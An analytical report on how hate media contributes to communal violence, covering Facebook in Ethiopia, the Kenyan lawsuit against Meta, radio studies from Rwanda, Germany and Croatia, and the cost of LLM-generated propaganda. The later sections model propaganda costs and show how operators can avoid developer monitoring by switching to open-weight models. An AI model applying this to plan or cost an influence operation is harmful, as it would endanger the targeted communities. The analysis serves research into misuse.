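A platform with few reviewers depends heavily on classifiers, programs trained on labeled examples to flag posts that probably break the rules. Reuters reported from Haugen's documents that in 2020 Facebook had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo. Detection was still poor after the company built some. In June 2022 the campaign group Global Witness submitted 12 advertisements that called for the killing of Amhara, Oromo or Tigrayan people, to see whether Facebook would accept them. Facebook approved all 12, and Global Witness withdrew them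 before anyone could see them. Global Witness is an interested party in the lawsuit, but its test was simple, and Meta did not dispute the result and said the advertisements should not have passed.

### Ranking by engagement

Facebook predicts how each user will respond to a post and moves up the posts likely to get a response. From early 2018 it built this ranking around a measure called "meaningful social interactions". *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the original weights were one point for a like, five for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. A furious comment could therefore count for far more than a like. A post that started a quarrel could spread further than one that people quietly approved of, and its author paid nothing for the extra reach.

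Facebook staff had proposed "soft actions", measures short of removing a post, for countries in crisis. According to an internal document that Amnesty quotes, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to apply them broadly, and staff would not launch them if they substantially reduced engagement. Gathimba treats the document as evidence that Facebook preferred soft actions to taking posts down. The quoted words better support Amnesty's reading that Facebook held back the soft actions themselves. The same document lists Ethiopia among the countries where Facebook would try them temporarily, so the company had not ignored the country entirely.

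Haugen told Congress that Facebook had ranked posts by engagement without safeguards in most languages, and that this was causing things like the ethnic violence in Ethiopia. Her documents are good evidence that the company knew of the risk and was badly prepared for it, but much weaker evidence about the cause of the violence, because they describe the system in general and not how many people any particular post moved to act. The UN-appointed commission was more cautious, concluding that hate speech, especially online, had stoked tensions and made people targets, but leaving the full extent of its contribution for further investigation.

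### Meta's account

Meta has said it invested heavily in moderation and removed hateful content, according to The Star's *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence* (2025). Soon after the violence of mid-2020, the company translated its rules into Amharic and Oromo for the first time. In November 2021, it reported acting on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October, about 98% of them before any user complained. That month it also removed a post in which Abiy urged citizens to bury the TPLF.

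The 98% is a share of the posts that Facebook caught, so it doesn't measure how many the company missed. Users had reported the posts about Meareg.

Meta told Amnesty in 2023 that Ethiopia was a priority country and described its work there since 2020, including consultations and improvements in moderation. It said it fundamentally disagreed with Amnesty's findings but could not respond in full because of the lawsuit. Its Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, had recommended an independent assessment of how people used Facebook to spread hatred and rumors in Ethiopia. Meta replied in January 2022 that it would "assess the feasibility". Amnesty found no sign by October 2023 that the work had begun.

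### The lawsuit in Kenya

Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, filed their petition in the High Court in Nairobi on 14 December 2022. They want Meta to stop recommending incitement, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages, and apologize for the death of Abrham's father, Meareg Amare, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, a British group that supports them. They also want about $2 billion in compensation, which would go into two funds, one for victims of ordinary posts and the other for victims of sponsored ones (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2025). Amnesty has a formal interest in the case, which is a reason to read its report with some care.

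Meta asked the court to strike out the case. It argued that it is an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in California courts. Its contractor in Nairobi had also stopped moderating content in March 2023. The petitioners replied that reviewers in Nairobi had been responsible for reviewing the posts at the time, and that a claim about fundamental rights is not a contract dispute.

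On 3 April 2025 Judge Lawrence Mugambi rejected Meta's application. He held that the High Court could consider what moderators based in Kenya had done or failed to do, even if the effects occurred elsewhere. He also asked the chief justice to assign a bench of at least three judges, because the petition raised unsettled questions of public importance. The ruling did not decide whether Facebook had contributed to Meareg's death.

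Meta appealed. Foxglove reported a hearing in Nairobi in mid-2026 and expected the result within months. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes two other Kenyan lawsuits, both by content moderators, in which Meta made similar objections and lost. Almost four years after the filing, the parties were still arguing over procedure. The next High Court hearing, set for 12 November 2026, was to address Meta's opposition to new evidence the petitioners wanted to add.

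### What the posts cost their writers

The posts about Meareg required an accusation, a photograph and an address. Whoever wrote them had to know something about the professor but needed no skill with words, and a language model could have saved them perhaps a few minutes. The commenters who urged others to hurry needed even less. Facebook distributed the posts for free, and the petitioners say at least one stayed up for more than a year, so nobody had to keep writing replacements.

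Under these conditions, a language model probably adds little to the danger. It would matter more on a platform that removed incitement quickly, because it could reword posts as fast as moderators deleted them. Large numbers of machine-written posts could also do harm where moderation is already weak, by overwhelming the few reviewers and further delaying their response to urgent complaints. But in October 2021, Facebook failed to act in time on complaints about only a handful of posts that named one man.

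## How much propaganda adds to violence: evidence from radio and social media

In Myanmar and Ethiopia, hateful posts and attacks often occurred close together, but timing alone doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without the posts. Economists have tried to work this out by comparing places whose access to hate media differed for reasons unrelated to local hatred. The best-known estimate is that broadcasts by the Rwandan radio station RTLM caused about a tenth of participation in the 1994 genocide.

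### Why correlation misleads

If villages with good reception of a hate station are more violent than villages without it, the station may have caused the difference, or its owners may have put the transmitter where hostility was already strong. Hostile people are also more likely to tune in, and violence can itself produce hate media, as when an attack prompts a flood of angry posts.

The same problem can hide a real effect. RTLM's main transmitter stood on a mountain in northwestern Rwanda, the political base of several hardliners. Fewer Tutsi lived in the north, and the Tutsi-led rebels advanced from there, stopping the killing as they went. Someone who simply compared regions might have concluded that the station reduced violence.

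Researchers therefore look for cases where chance determined who had access. For example, FM radio travels roughly in a straight line, so a ridge can block the signal to one village but not its neighbor, for reasons unrelated to local politics.

Internet outages offer another way to test whether media adds to violence. If attacks on a minority usually rise in weeks with many hostile posts, but not when Facebook is down, the posts were probably contributing. Both methods assume that the ridge or outage affects violence only through the media. This assumption can fail, because a ridge that blocks radio may also keep out militias, and an outage also cuts off private messages.

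### RTLM and the Rwandan hills

In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills in this way. He used software to predict RTLM's signal for squares of land 90 meters wide, then calculated the share of each village that could receive the station. He compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for altitude, ruggedness and distance from the transmitter. Most of the remaining difference in reception came from whether a hilltop happened to block the signal.

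He measured participation using the records of the gacaca courts, community courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try genocide suspects. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organized violence, mostly as members of local militias, and about 433,000 for individual violence. His sample covers 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018), a reanalysis of the same data, reports that the median village could receive RTLM in only a tenth of its area. Coverage varied widely between villages, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points.

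A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage raised the number of people prosecuted by 12–13%. By the same estimate, a village with full coverage would have had 62–69% more participants than one with none. This second range is less reliable because only 104 villages could receive the station in at least half their area.

The broadcasts also affected villages that could not receive them. Militia participation was about 48% higher where coverage in other villages within ten kilometers was one standard deviation higher. Coverage in nearby villages had no such effect on individual violence. Interviews with killers suggest that militia violence spread this way because militiamen drove in from the surrounding hills to lead the larger attacks and pressed local men to keep up with them.

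Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of participation, and radio might have affected who went to court. As a check, Yanagizawa-Drott looked at reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, and found no measurable effect. A later household survey also found that mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more children, especially sons. Both results make it less likely that geography or the choice of whom to prosecute explains the main finding. The evidence is weaker for violence by individuals than for violence by militias, and there are no records of who listened.

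### How many would have taken part anyway

The estimates imply the following numbers, if prosecutions stand in for participants. They are rounded, so the columns do not add up exactly.

| Kind of violence | Prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Would have taken part anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000 (29%) | 55,000 |
| Individual | 433,000 | 28,000 (6.5%) | 405,000 |
| Total | 510,000 | 51,000 (9.9%) | 459,000 |

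RTLM added a very large number of attackers, though for each one it added, nine others would have taken part without it. If deaths rose in proportion to prosecutions, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

The national figure of 10% is low partly because few people could hear RTLM. Only about 20% of the population had reception, according to Danning's account of the data. The estimate implies that in a village with full coverage, about 40 of every 100 participants would not have taken part without the broadcasts. A hate station's effect on the people who hear it could therefore be larger than 10%.

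The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed without RTLM. But hardliners without their station might have taken over Radio Rwanda sooner or sent more men from door to door, so the true difference could have been smaller.

### Straus's case against "radio machete"

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus tests the idea that RTLM was a weapon in the genocide and finds little support for it. Many accounts describe the station this way, and some call it "radio machete".

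Straus's first objection is that the area RTLM reached did not match where the killings happened. The genocide was nationwide, while a radio technician told the Rwanda tribunal that the station reached Kigali and parts of the west. Straus had no exact map of the signal, so he compared four possible ranges with the dates when violence began in about two thirds of Rwanda's communes. None of the ranges matched the dates well, and killing started early in many places that RTLM probably did not reach.

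The timing of the broadcasts did not match the killing well. Most of the killing took place in April, but the broadcasts became consistently inflammatory only from mid-May. In the Media case, the judges listed about ten attacks that came after a person or place was named on air. Even 200 would have been a small share of all the attacks. However, the evidence on what was broadcast is thin, because only four of the 34 available transcripts definitely come from the first month.

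In 2002 Straus surveyed 210 convicted men and women who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered a question on whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said no. Nobody named it as the most important reason. Most said they were visited or summoned by officials, local notables or violent young men, who went from house to house or recruited in markets and bars. Prisoners may have lied, but anyone looking for an excuse could easily have blamed the radio.

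Straus gives more weight to the war that resumed after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilize people in every village, and a long history of sorting Rwandans by ethnicity. In some areas, moderates held off the violence until hardliners took control, and then large numbers of ordinary men joined in. Danning, drawing on the researcher Omar McDoom, describes Maraba commune, where killing began almost two weeks after the assassination and one day after the new president visited. Most local Tutsi were dead within four days.

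Straus still accepts that broadcasts in and around Kigali prompted particular attacks, and that RTLM showed listeners who was in power. The minority who said radio had incited them had also committed more violence and were more likely to have led others, but they may have tuned in because they were already extreme.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Straus denies that radio was the main cause of the genocide, and Yanagizawa-Drott's figures are consistent with this view. Fifteen percent of Straus's respondents said radio had led them to take part, which is similar in size to the 10% estimate, though the two figures measure different things.

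The survey would also have missed much of the effect found in the village data. Suppose a broadcast persuades a militia leader, who then recruits 20 men in the next valley. If asked years later why they joined, those men would truthfully name the leader. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews as evidence of this pattern, and nearly three quarters of the militia participation he attributes to RTLM comes from spillovers of this kind.

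The first of two real disagreements is about the station's range. The technician testified that the mountain transmitter was weaker than the one in Kigali, but Yanagizawa-Drott used government specifications that list the mountain transmitter at 1,000 watts and the Kigali one at 100. His map should be more accurate than Straus's guesses.

The other is about timing, where Straus's objection still has force. The court data show how many people took part but not when each joined, so they cannot explain how the station added so many participants if its worst broadcasts came after most of the killing. According to Danning, Hollie Nyseth Brehm's dissertation did find that violence began earlier in communes with better RTLM coverage. She later found no link between coverage and the level of killing in a commune. The later finding is a weak test of the village result, because averaging over communes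 removes the local differences that Yanagizawa-Drott relied on.

Danning argues that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and at neighbors' houses, and probably carried radios to fields on the slopes, where the signal was better. One militiaman spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

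Danning also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps predict how many of its people took part in the violence. His model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it. He wrote the article while working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, a free-speech organization, but he published his data and the test is reasonable.

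This is only weak evidence against an effect, though. Villages differed widely for other reasons, so a real increase of 12% might hardly change their ranking. And if people without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would tend to understate the station's influence. The claim that RTLM drew additional people into the militias seems fairly well supported, but the exact figure of 10% deserves little confidence.

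### Nazi radio and existing antisemitism

German radio began to favor the democratic government in 1929 and served Hitler after January 1933, so researchers could check whether its effect on the vote changed direction too. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) estimate that the Nazis, who won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, the party won 43.9%, about three points more than it would have won without radio.

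For the later 1930s, the researchers looked at what ordinary Germans did to Jews. Where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger, 21% more Jews were deported up to 1942, compared with an average of about 12 per city. Many of these deportations followed denunciations by other Germans. There were also 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, or less than half a letter more per city.

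These averages combine opposite effects. The researchers treated massacres of Jews during the Black Death, in the 14th century, as a sign of long-standing antisemitism. The radio's effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average in cities with such a massacre. In cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no massacre, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28% and letters by 45%. Listeners there may have recognized the propaganda as false and trusted the regime less.

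The result was weakest for the outcome closest to communal violence, the attacks on synagogues in November 1938. The radio signal had no clear effect on these attacks, except for a small one in places with very unequal landholding. Party officials organized most of the attacks, which may therefore have depended little on public opinion.

The German design is weaker than the Rwandan one in one respect. Much of Germany is flat, so Adena and colleagues had to rely partly on distance from the transmitters, and places close to a transmitter may differ in other ways. Earlier election results and crime rates show almost no relation to the later signal, which reduces this concern. Deportations depended on the police as well as on the neighbors who denounced people.

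### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Hate media can also inflame the people it attacks. Serbs and Croats fought a war from 1991 to 1995, and more than ten years later Serbian public radio still reached some Croatian villages near the border. For *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (2012; journal version 2014), DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues took a portable radio to the center of 139 villages and could hear a Serbian public station in 16 of them.

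Extreme Croatian nationalist parties won 2.3 percentage points more of the vote in those 16 villages, on a base of about 7%. Graffiti insulting Serbs was also more common there. The researchers estimate that the broadcasts changed the votes of 3–4% of the people exposed to them. Hungarian radio, which few Croats can understand, made no difference.

They also ran an experiment with 80 ethnic Croatian students in Vukovar, a town that the war had devastated. Some heard only Croatian stations, while others heard both Croatian and Serbian ones. Those who heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs, particularly if they heard the nationalist public broadcaster. Their attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

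The study covers votes, graffiti and opinions, so it contains no evidence that anyone attacked a Serb because of the radio. Sixteen villages is also a small sample. The study matters for communal violence as evidence that a broadcaster can radicalize unintended listeners who reject everything it says.

### Facebook, VK and hate crime

Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz applied the outage method to Germany in *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), which covers the years after large numbers of refugees arrived in 2015. They measured weekly hostility using posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD. They estimated each town's Facebook use by counting local followers of pages including Nutella's, which has no obvious connection to politics.

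In weeks with more posts about refugees, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with heavy Facebook use. During internet and Facebook outages, this link largely disappeared. In 2018, *The New York Times* reported from an early version of the study that towns with Facebook use one standard deviation above average had about 50% more attacks. This widely repeated figure is a correlation. The outages are evidence that Facebook contributed to the attacks, but they do not confirm an effect that large. They were also short, so they may have delayed some attacks rather than prevented them.

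*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues, estimates the effect of VK, Russia's largest social network, on ethnic hate crime by using an accident in how the network spread. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, studied in Saint Petersburg, and the network spread early to the home cities of his fellow students. Where more people used VK for this reason, hate crime increased, but only in cities where nationalists had been strong before VK existed. The increase was larger for crimes with several attackers. The main weakness is that the design measures the combined effect of everything VK offered, from hateful posts to a convenient way of finding friends, and cannot isolate the effect of propaganda.

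Müller and Schwarz later found a similar pattern in the United States, where crimes against Muslims rose more in counties with heavy Twitter use after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign. With Rafael Jiménez Durán, they also studied a German law that from 2018 threatened platforms with large fines for leaving illegal hate speech online. Attacks on refugees then fell slightly more in towns with many far-right Facebook users than elsewhere, which suggests that removing posts can prevent some violence.

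All these studies cover scattered crimes in countries with working police forces. They are better evidence about individuals and small groups who go out to hurt someone than about a crowd that burns down a neighborhood.

### Changing minds and signaling

Propaganda can lead to violence in two ways. It can persuade people to hate or fear a group they had tolerated. It can also signal to people who already hate the group that others are about to act, or that nobody will punish them for joining in.

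RTLM used both. It called Tutsi cockroaches and presented killing them as self-defense. It also made clear that the new government wanted the killing, would not punish anyone for it, and would treat Hutu who refused as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers killed thousands of moderate Hutu, so listeners had reason to believe the threat. Many killers also wanted their victims' cattle and roofing metal, and learned from the broadcasts that they could take these safely.

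The German evidence suggests that persuasion explains at least part of the effect. Adena and colleagues point out that a signal that attackers are safe might have no effect on tolerant people, but it should not make them less likely to denounce a neighbor. The Vukovar experiment also shows a change in attitudes, since the students had nobody to attack and no punishment to fear.

Other findings fit signaling better. VK increased group crimes more than crimes by lone attackers, which suggests that it helped people find accomplices. In Rwanda, militia participation hardly changed as RTLM's coverage of a village grew from a low level, then rose sharply once much of the village could hear the station. Men may have been more willing to join when they knew that their neighbors had heard the same broadcast. But the margins of error for that pattern are wide, and Yanagizawa-Drott accepts that he cannot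 separate the possible mechanisms.

The distinction affects who can send an effective message. Almost anyone can try to persuade, but a promise of impunity is believable only from someone who appears to control the police or the army, as RTLM's speakers did after 6 April 1994. An anonymous account cannot make that promise believable, however well written its posts are. Its posts might still make readers think that a crowd is forming, especially if many accounts seem to agree.

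### What a larger supply of messages would change

Almost all of these studies compare people who had access to a hostile source with people who had less access or none. None measures what happens when people who already receive such messages get ten times as many. The difference matters because language models make additional messages cheap to produce but do not build transmitters or social networks.

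Additional messages to the same people probably have diminishing effects. A farmer who heard RTLM every day would have learned little from a second station with the same content. Even on the generous assumption that doubling the station's output would have doubled its effect, Yanagizawa-Drott's figures imply only another 51,000 participants, an increase of 10%. His estimate for full coverage implies that if RTLM had reached every village, there would have been about 750,000 participants instead of 510,000. That extrapolation goes far beyond his data and the true number could be very different, but it shows why reaching new people could matter much more than sending more messages to the same audience.

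The German work on Facebook comes closest to measuring volume, because it tracks the number of hostile posts each week. Weeks with more posts also had more attacks in places where people could see the posts. But the number of posts also depends on events, and news about refugees may produce both angrier posts and angrier people. The outages only partly solve this problem, since they show that Facebook spread the anger but not that additional posts created it.

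Who receives the additional messages may matter as much as how many are sent. The German and Russian studies found effects mainly where hostility was already strong. Danning cites research from the United States which found that broadband access increased racial hate crime only in areas with more racism. Messages sent everywhere would therefore do most of their harm in a few places, and might provoke resistance in others. If inciters could identify the places where hostility was already strong, they would need far fewer messages, so cheap writing would save them less money.

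## What language models do to the cost of writing and translating propaganda

An inciter who wants to reach a new audience has to write material in that audience's language or find someone who will. Language models have made this work much cheaper. The total saving depends on whether a person still checks the drafts and on the operation's other costs.

### Musser's cost model

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of having people write short social media posts with the cost of having them review a model's drafts. If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars.

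Musser took the wages and output from journalists' reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that ran fake accounts, advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015. In 2022 a reporter interviewed for a job at Cyber Front Z, an apparently related outfit, which expected 200 comments per shift. These and similar reports gave wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across random combinations of those values, a post cost 44 cents on average.

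With a model, the cost of each usable post is:

(w/(αL) + c) / p

Here α is the number of drafts a person can generate and review in the time it takes to write one post, c is the model's fee per draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable, after a light edit if necessary. The formula divides by p because the operator also pays for rejected drafts.

The fee for using the model is small compared with wages, so the model saves money roughly whenever the number of drafts a person can review in the time it takes to write one post (α) is greater than the average number of drafts needed to get a usable one (1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable). If a reviewer can get through six drafts in that time, the model breaks even when one draft in six is usable. Musser varied α from 2 to 10 and found that, on average, the model broke even when about 25% of drafts were usable, with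 95% of the simulated cases between 12% and 51%.

If 75% of drafts were usable, the cost of content would fall by just over two thirds. That would save about $3 million on a campaign of ten million posts, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. A state could realistically post that many. Musser estimated, from the sizes of the files that Twitter released on removed accounts, that actors linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

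The estimate of reviewing speed is the weakest part of the cost model, because it comes from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code. Almost all the wages used in the model are Russian. The model also leaves out improvements in quality, such as fewer of the foreign-sounding mistakes that have helped investigators recognize covert networks.

Musser also asked whether developers could make misuse expensive by monitoring users and blocking offenders. Musser assumed that each block would create half an hour to two hours of extra work for the operator. If 75% of drafts were usable, a developer would have to catch about 4% of all outputs before human writers were cheaper again. But an operator can switch to an open-weight model, which nobody monitors. If 70% of that model's drafts were usable, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of the ten-million-post campaign,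 a quarter of what the operator had saved.

Even for a state, secretly training a new model would rarely make financial sense. It would cost less than adapting an open-weight model only if the state produced more than roughly 410 million posts. One estimate that Musser cites puts the Chinese government's output at 448 million comments a year, but many separate officials write those, and none of them would produce enough to recover the cost.

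### The same comparison at late-2026 prices

Developers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. In 2023 OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for its most powerful model, GPT-4. By September 2026 its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 per million tokens for input and $50 for output, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Its cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, cost 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). The mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, costs $2 for input and $10 for output, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

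Competition is one reason for the price cuts. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes an 80% cut in the price of Luna's predecessor three weeks after its launch, when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American developers.

The table below applies Musser's formula to these prices, using the midpoints of the 2023 ranges: a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts written an hour, and six drafts reviewed in the time it takes to write one post. It also assumes that 75% of drafts are usable and that each draft from the 2026 models uses 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. A post is only about 40 tokens long, but many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers usually charge for it.

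| How the operator produces posts | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| People write everything | 36.5 cents | none |
| 2023 model, human review | 9.4 cents | 74% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, human review | 8.9 cents | 76% |
| GPT-6 Luna, human review | 8.1 cents | 78% |
| A free model, human review | 8.1 cents | 78% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no review | 0.04 cents | 99.9% |

The 2023 row shows a larger saving than Musser's average because it uses midpoints instead of the whole range of values.

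If a person reads every draft, the fall in model prices since 2023 makes almost no difference to the total cost, because the reviewer's wage was already most of it. Without a reviewer, a million usable posts would cost about $400, compared with $365,000 for human writers. The $400 estimate assumes that the model complies, since refusals reduce the usable share.

In 2023 Musser expected most operators to keep their reviewers, except those who only wanted to distract people and didn't need each post to be good. Current models need less checking, at least in English, so more operators can probably do without a reviewer. If so, improvements in the models have reduced the cost of propaganda more than cuts in the price of using them.

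Prices will probably keep falling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by the institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

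Over three years, a 13-fold annual fall makes a given capability about 2,200 times cheaper, while a 5-fold fall makes it 125 times cheaper. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows as a capability ages, from about 75-fold a year at first to under 5-fold two years later. Writing a passable English post is an old capability, so the lower figures may be more accurate for it. The Epoch AI benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not political writing. The choice of estimate hardly matters for an operator who still pays reviewers, since even a free model would leave the cost at 8.1 cents.

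### When writing is only part of the budget

The savings Musser describes apply only to producing content. An operation may also need accounts, followers, equipment and people to manage them, and Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing for them.

Suppose that writing makes up a share s of the total budget and becomes k times cheaper, while everything else costs the same as before. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

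1 − s + s/k

If writing was 30% of an operator's budget and becomes 20 times cheaper, the operator still pays 0.7 + 0.3/20, or 71.5% of the old total. If writing was 80% of the budget, the operator pays 0.2 + 0.8/20, or 24%. The 30% and 80% shares are illustrative. Even if writing became free, the operator would still pay 70% of the old total in the first case and 20% in the second.

A 20-fold saving depends on people checking only some of the drafts. If a reviewer reads every draft, as in the table, writing becomes only about 4.5 times cheaper, and the total costs fall to 77% and 38% of the original.

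Nobody has published a breakdown of the budget for Myanmar's military network, which employed as many as 700 people. The staff spent very little of their time writing the hateful posts, but they also wrote other material for fans and in comment threads, so writing as a whole could have taken much more of their time. A 20-fold reduction in writing time would have cut the staff needed from 700 to about 500 if writing took 30% of their time, or to about 170 if it took 80%.

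The Internet Research Agency's output also suggests that its staff spent only part of their time writing. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2025 paper, reports that about 400 people there produced almost 1,000 pieces a week at the height of the 2016 US election campaign. That is two or three pieces per person per week, while Musser's sources describe quotas of at least five posts an hour. Some of the pieces were blog posts, memes or fake personas, which take longer than a tweet, and the count may leave out work for other audiences. But these differences would have to be enormous for the staff to have spent most of their day drafting.

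### Small groups and the cost of entry

The same percentage saving can matter much more to a small group than to a state. A basic six-month campaign might cost $50,000, of which $40,000 goes to writers and translators. If their work becomes 20 times cheaper, the campaign costs $12,000. A government with a propaganda budget of several million dollars would hardly notice the difference, but a group that can raise only $15,000 could now afford the campaign. If writing and translation had made up only 30% of the original $50,000, the campaign would still cost $35,750, more than the group could raise.

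A lower entry cost can therefore bring in new actors even where it saves existing ones little. The radio evidence suggests that these newcomers could matter more than extra output from an established network if they address people nobody was trying to influence before.

Commercial firms may be the first to benefit. Musser cites research finding that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, said that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. This is an informed opinion. Eib gave no count of new firms, and Alethea sells protection against these operations.

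A local group that wants to turn a town against its neighbors may already be able to write its propaganda for free, as the Ethiopian users who posted about Meareg Amare apparently did. A model is more useful to people who don't know the local language, or who want a small group to look like a large movement.

Some propagandists may be slow to adopt a cheaper method. Musser points out that a department whose standing depends on its headcount has little reason to replace its writers. In the 2010s some analysts expected Russia to release many deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or images, but they remained a minor part of its operations for a long time, perhaps because the tools were hard to use. Chatbots are easy to use, and a small group has no bureaucracy to protect, so these obstacles have probably weakened.

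*Generative Propaganda*, an interview study, found that Indian influencers, political consultants and advertisers mainly wanted to persuade people, not deceive them, and that they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce their legal and reputational risks. Language models don't lower those risks, which may worry an identifiable person more than the cost of producing text.

### A Russian site before and after it adopted a model

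The best field evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected the site's articles before the BBC exposed it in December 2023, and analyzed 22,889 published from April to November of that year.

Until September 2023 the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced mentions of the original outlet with "DC Weekly". From 20 September the stories had original wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere the same day. One story from that day included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles included notes from the model about the slant the operators had asked for, such as a cynical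 tone toward the US government and NATO.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before the drop as a more cautious baseline.

The range of subjects also widened. A statistical measure of how many topics a typical article covered rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The site began to draw on Fox News and on Russian-language state media, which the model translated into English. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

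To check whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets moved readers toward the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

The site's costs are unknown. If the budget stayed the same, each article cost about 42% as much as before, and, by the bottleneck formula, production must have made up at least 58% of the old total cost. But the operators may have hired people or raised their spending at the same time, and Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out other internal changes.

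The model probably helped the operators most by letting them take ordinary news from almost anywhere and give it their own slant and new wording, which made the site look more like a real newspaper. Cheaper text was probably a smaller benefit, since copying and pasting already cost very little. The site's real purpose was to spread about a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, which tens of thousands of people repeated on social media. The operators had prepared those stories carefully, and the rewritten news mainly served as a backdrop, much as the celebrity pages did for Myanmar's military.

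The leaked notes suggest that at least one state-backed operation sometimes published articles without human review as early as 2023, since any attentive editor would have deleted a message from the model. That model was much weaker than today's. The operators also used it to score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite. The leaked notes did not ruin the site's credibility with readers, but they helped researchers identify how it worked.

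DC Weekly published in English for Americans and aimed to weaken support for Ukraine. An operator who wanted to inflame a conflict in Ethiopia or Myanmar would depend on how well a model handles the local languages.

### Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya and Hausa

Early language models did poorly in low-resource languages such as Burmese, Amharic, Tigrinya and Hausa. In 2023 Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT's translation in 204 languages and found that it did worse than conventional translation software in 84% of them, and that it was especially weak in African languages.

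By 2025 the best models had improved considerably but remained uneven. *AFRIDOC-MT*, by Alabi and colleagues, tested the translation of whole documents about health and technology between English and five African languages, including Amharic and Hausa. GPT-4o did better than the other general-purpose models. When translating into the African languages, some models stopped early, repeated words or produced text in the wrong language. A reviewer who knew the language would catch such errors at once, but an operator who did not might publish them.

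GPT-5 scored about 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba in OpenAI's own tests in August 2025, compared with about 90% in French and Spanish. The test was a multiple-choice exam that professional translators had prepared. Swahili and Yoruba each have many millions of speakers, so these scores may overstate how well the model handles Tigrinya.

*Global PIQA*, a test of everyday practical knowledge from October 2025, covers more than 100 languages, and many of its questions concern local foods and customs. Google reported an average score of 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro that November, but averages hide the weakest languages. *Global PIQA* reported gaps of up to 37 percentage points for low-resource languages, which is very large for questions with two possible answers. Open-weight models generally did worse than those that developers keep on their own servers.

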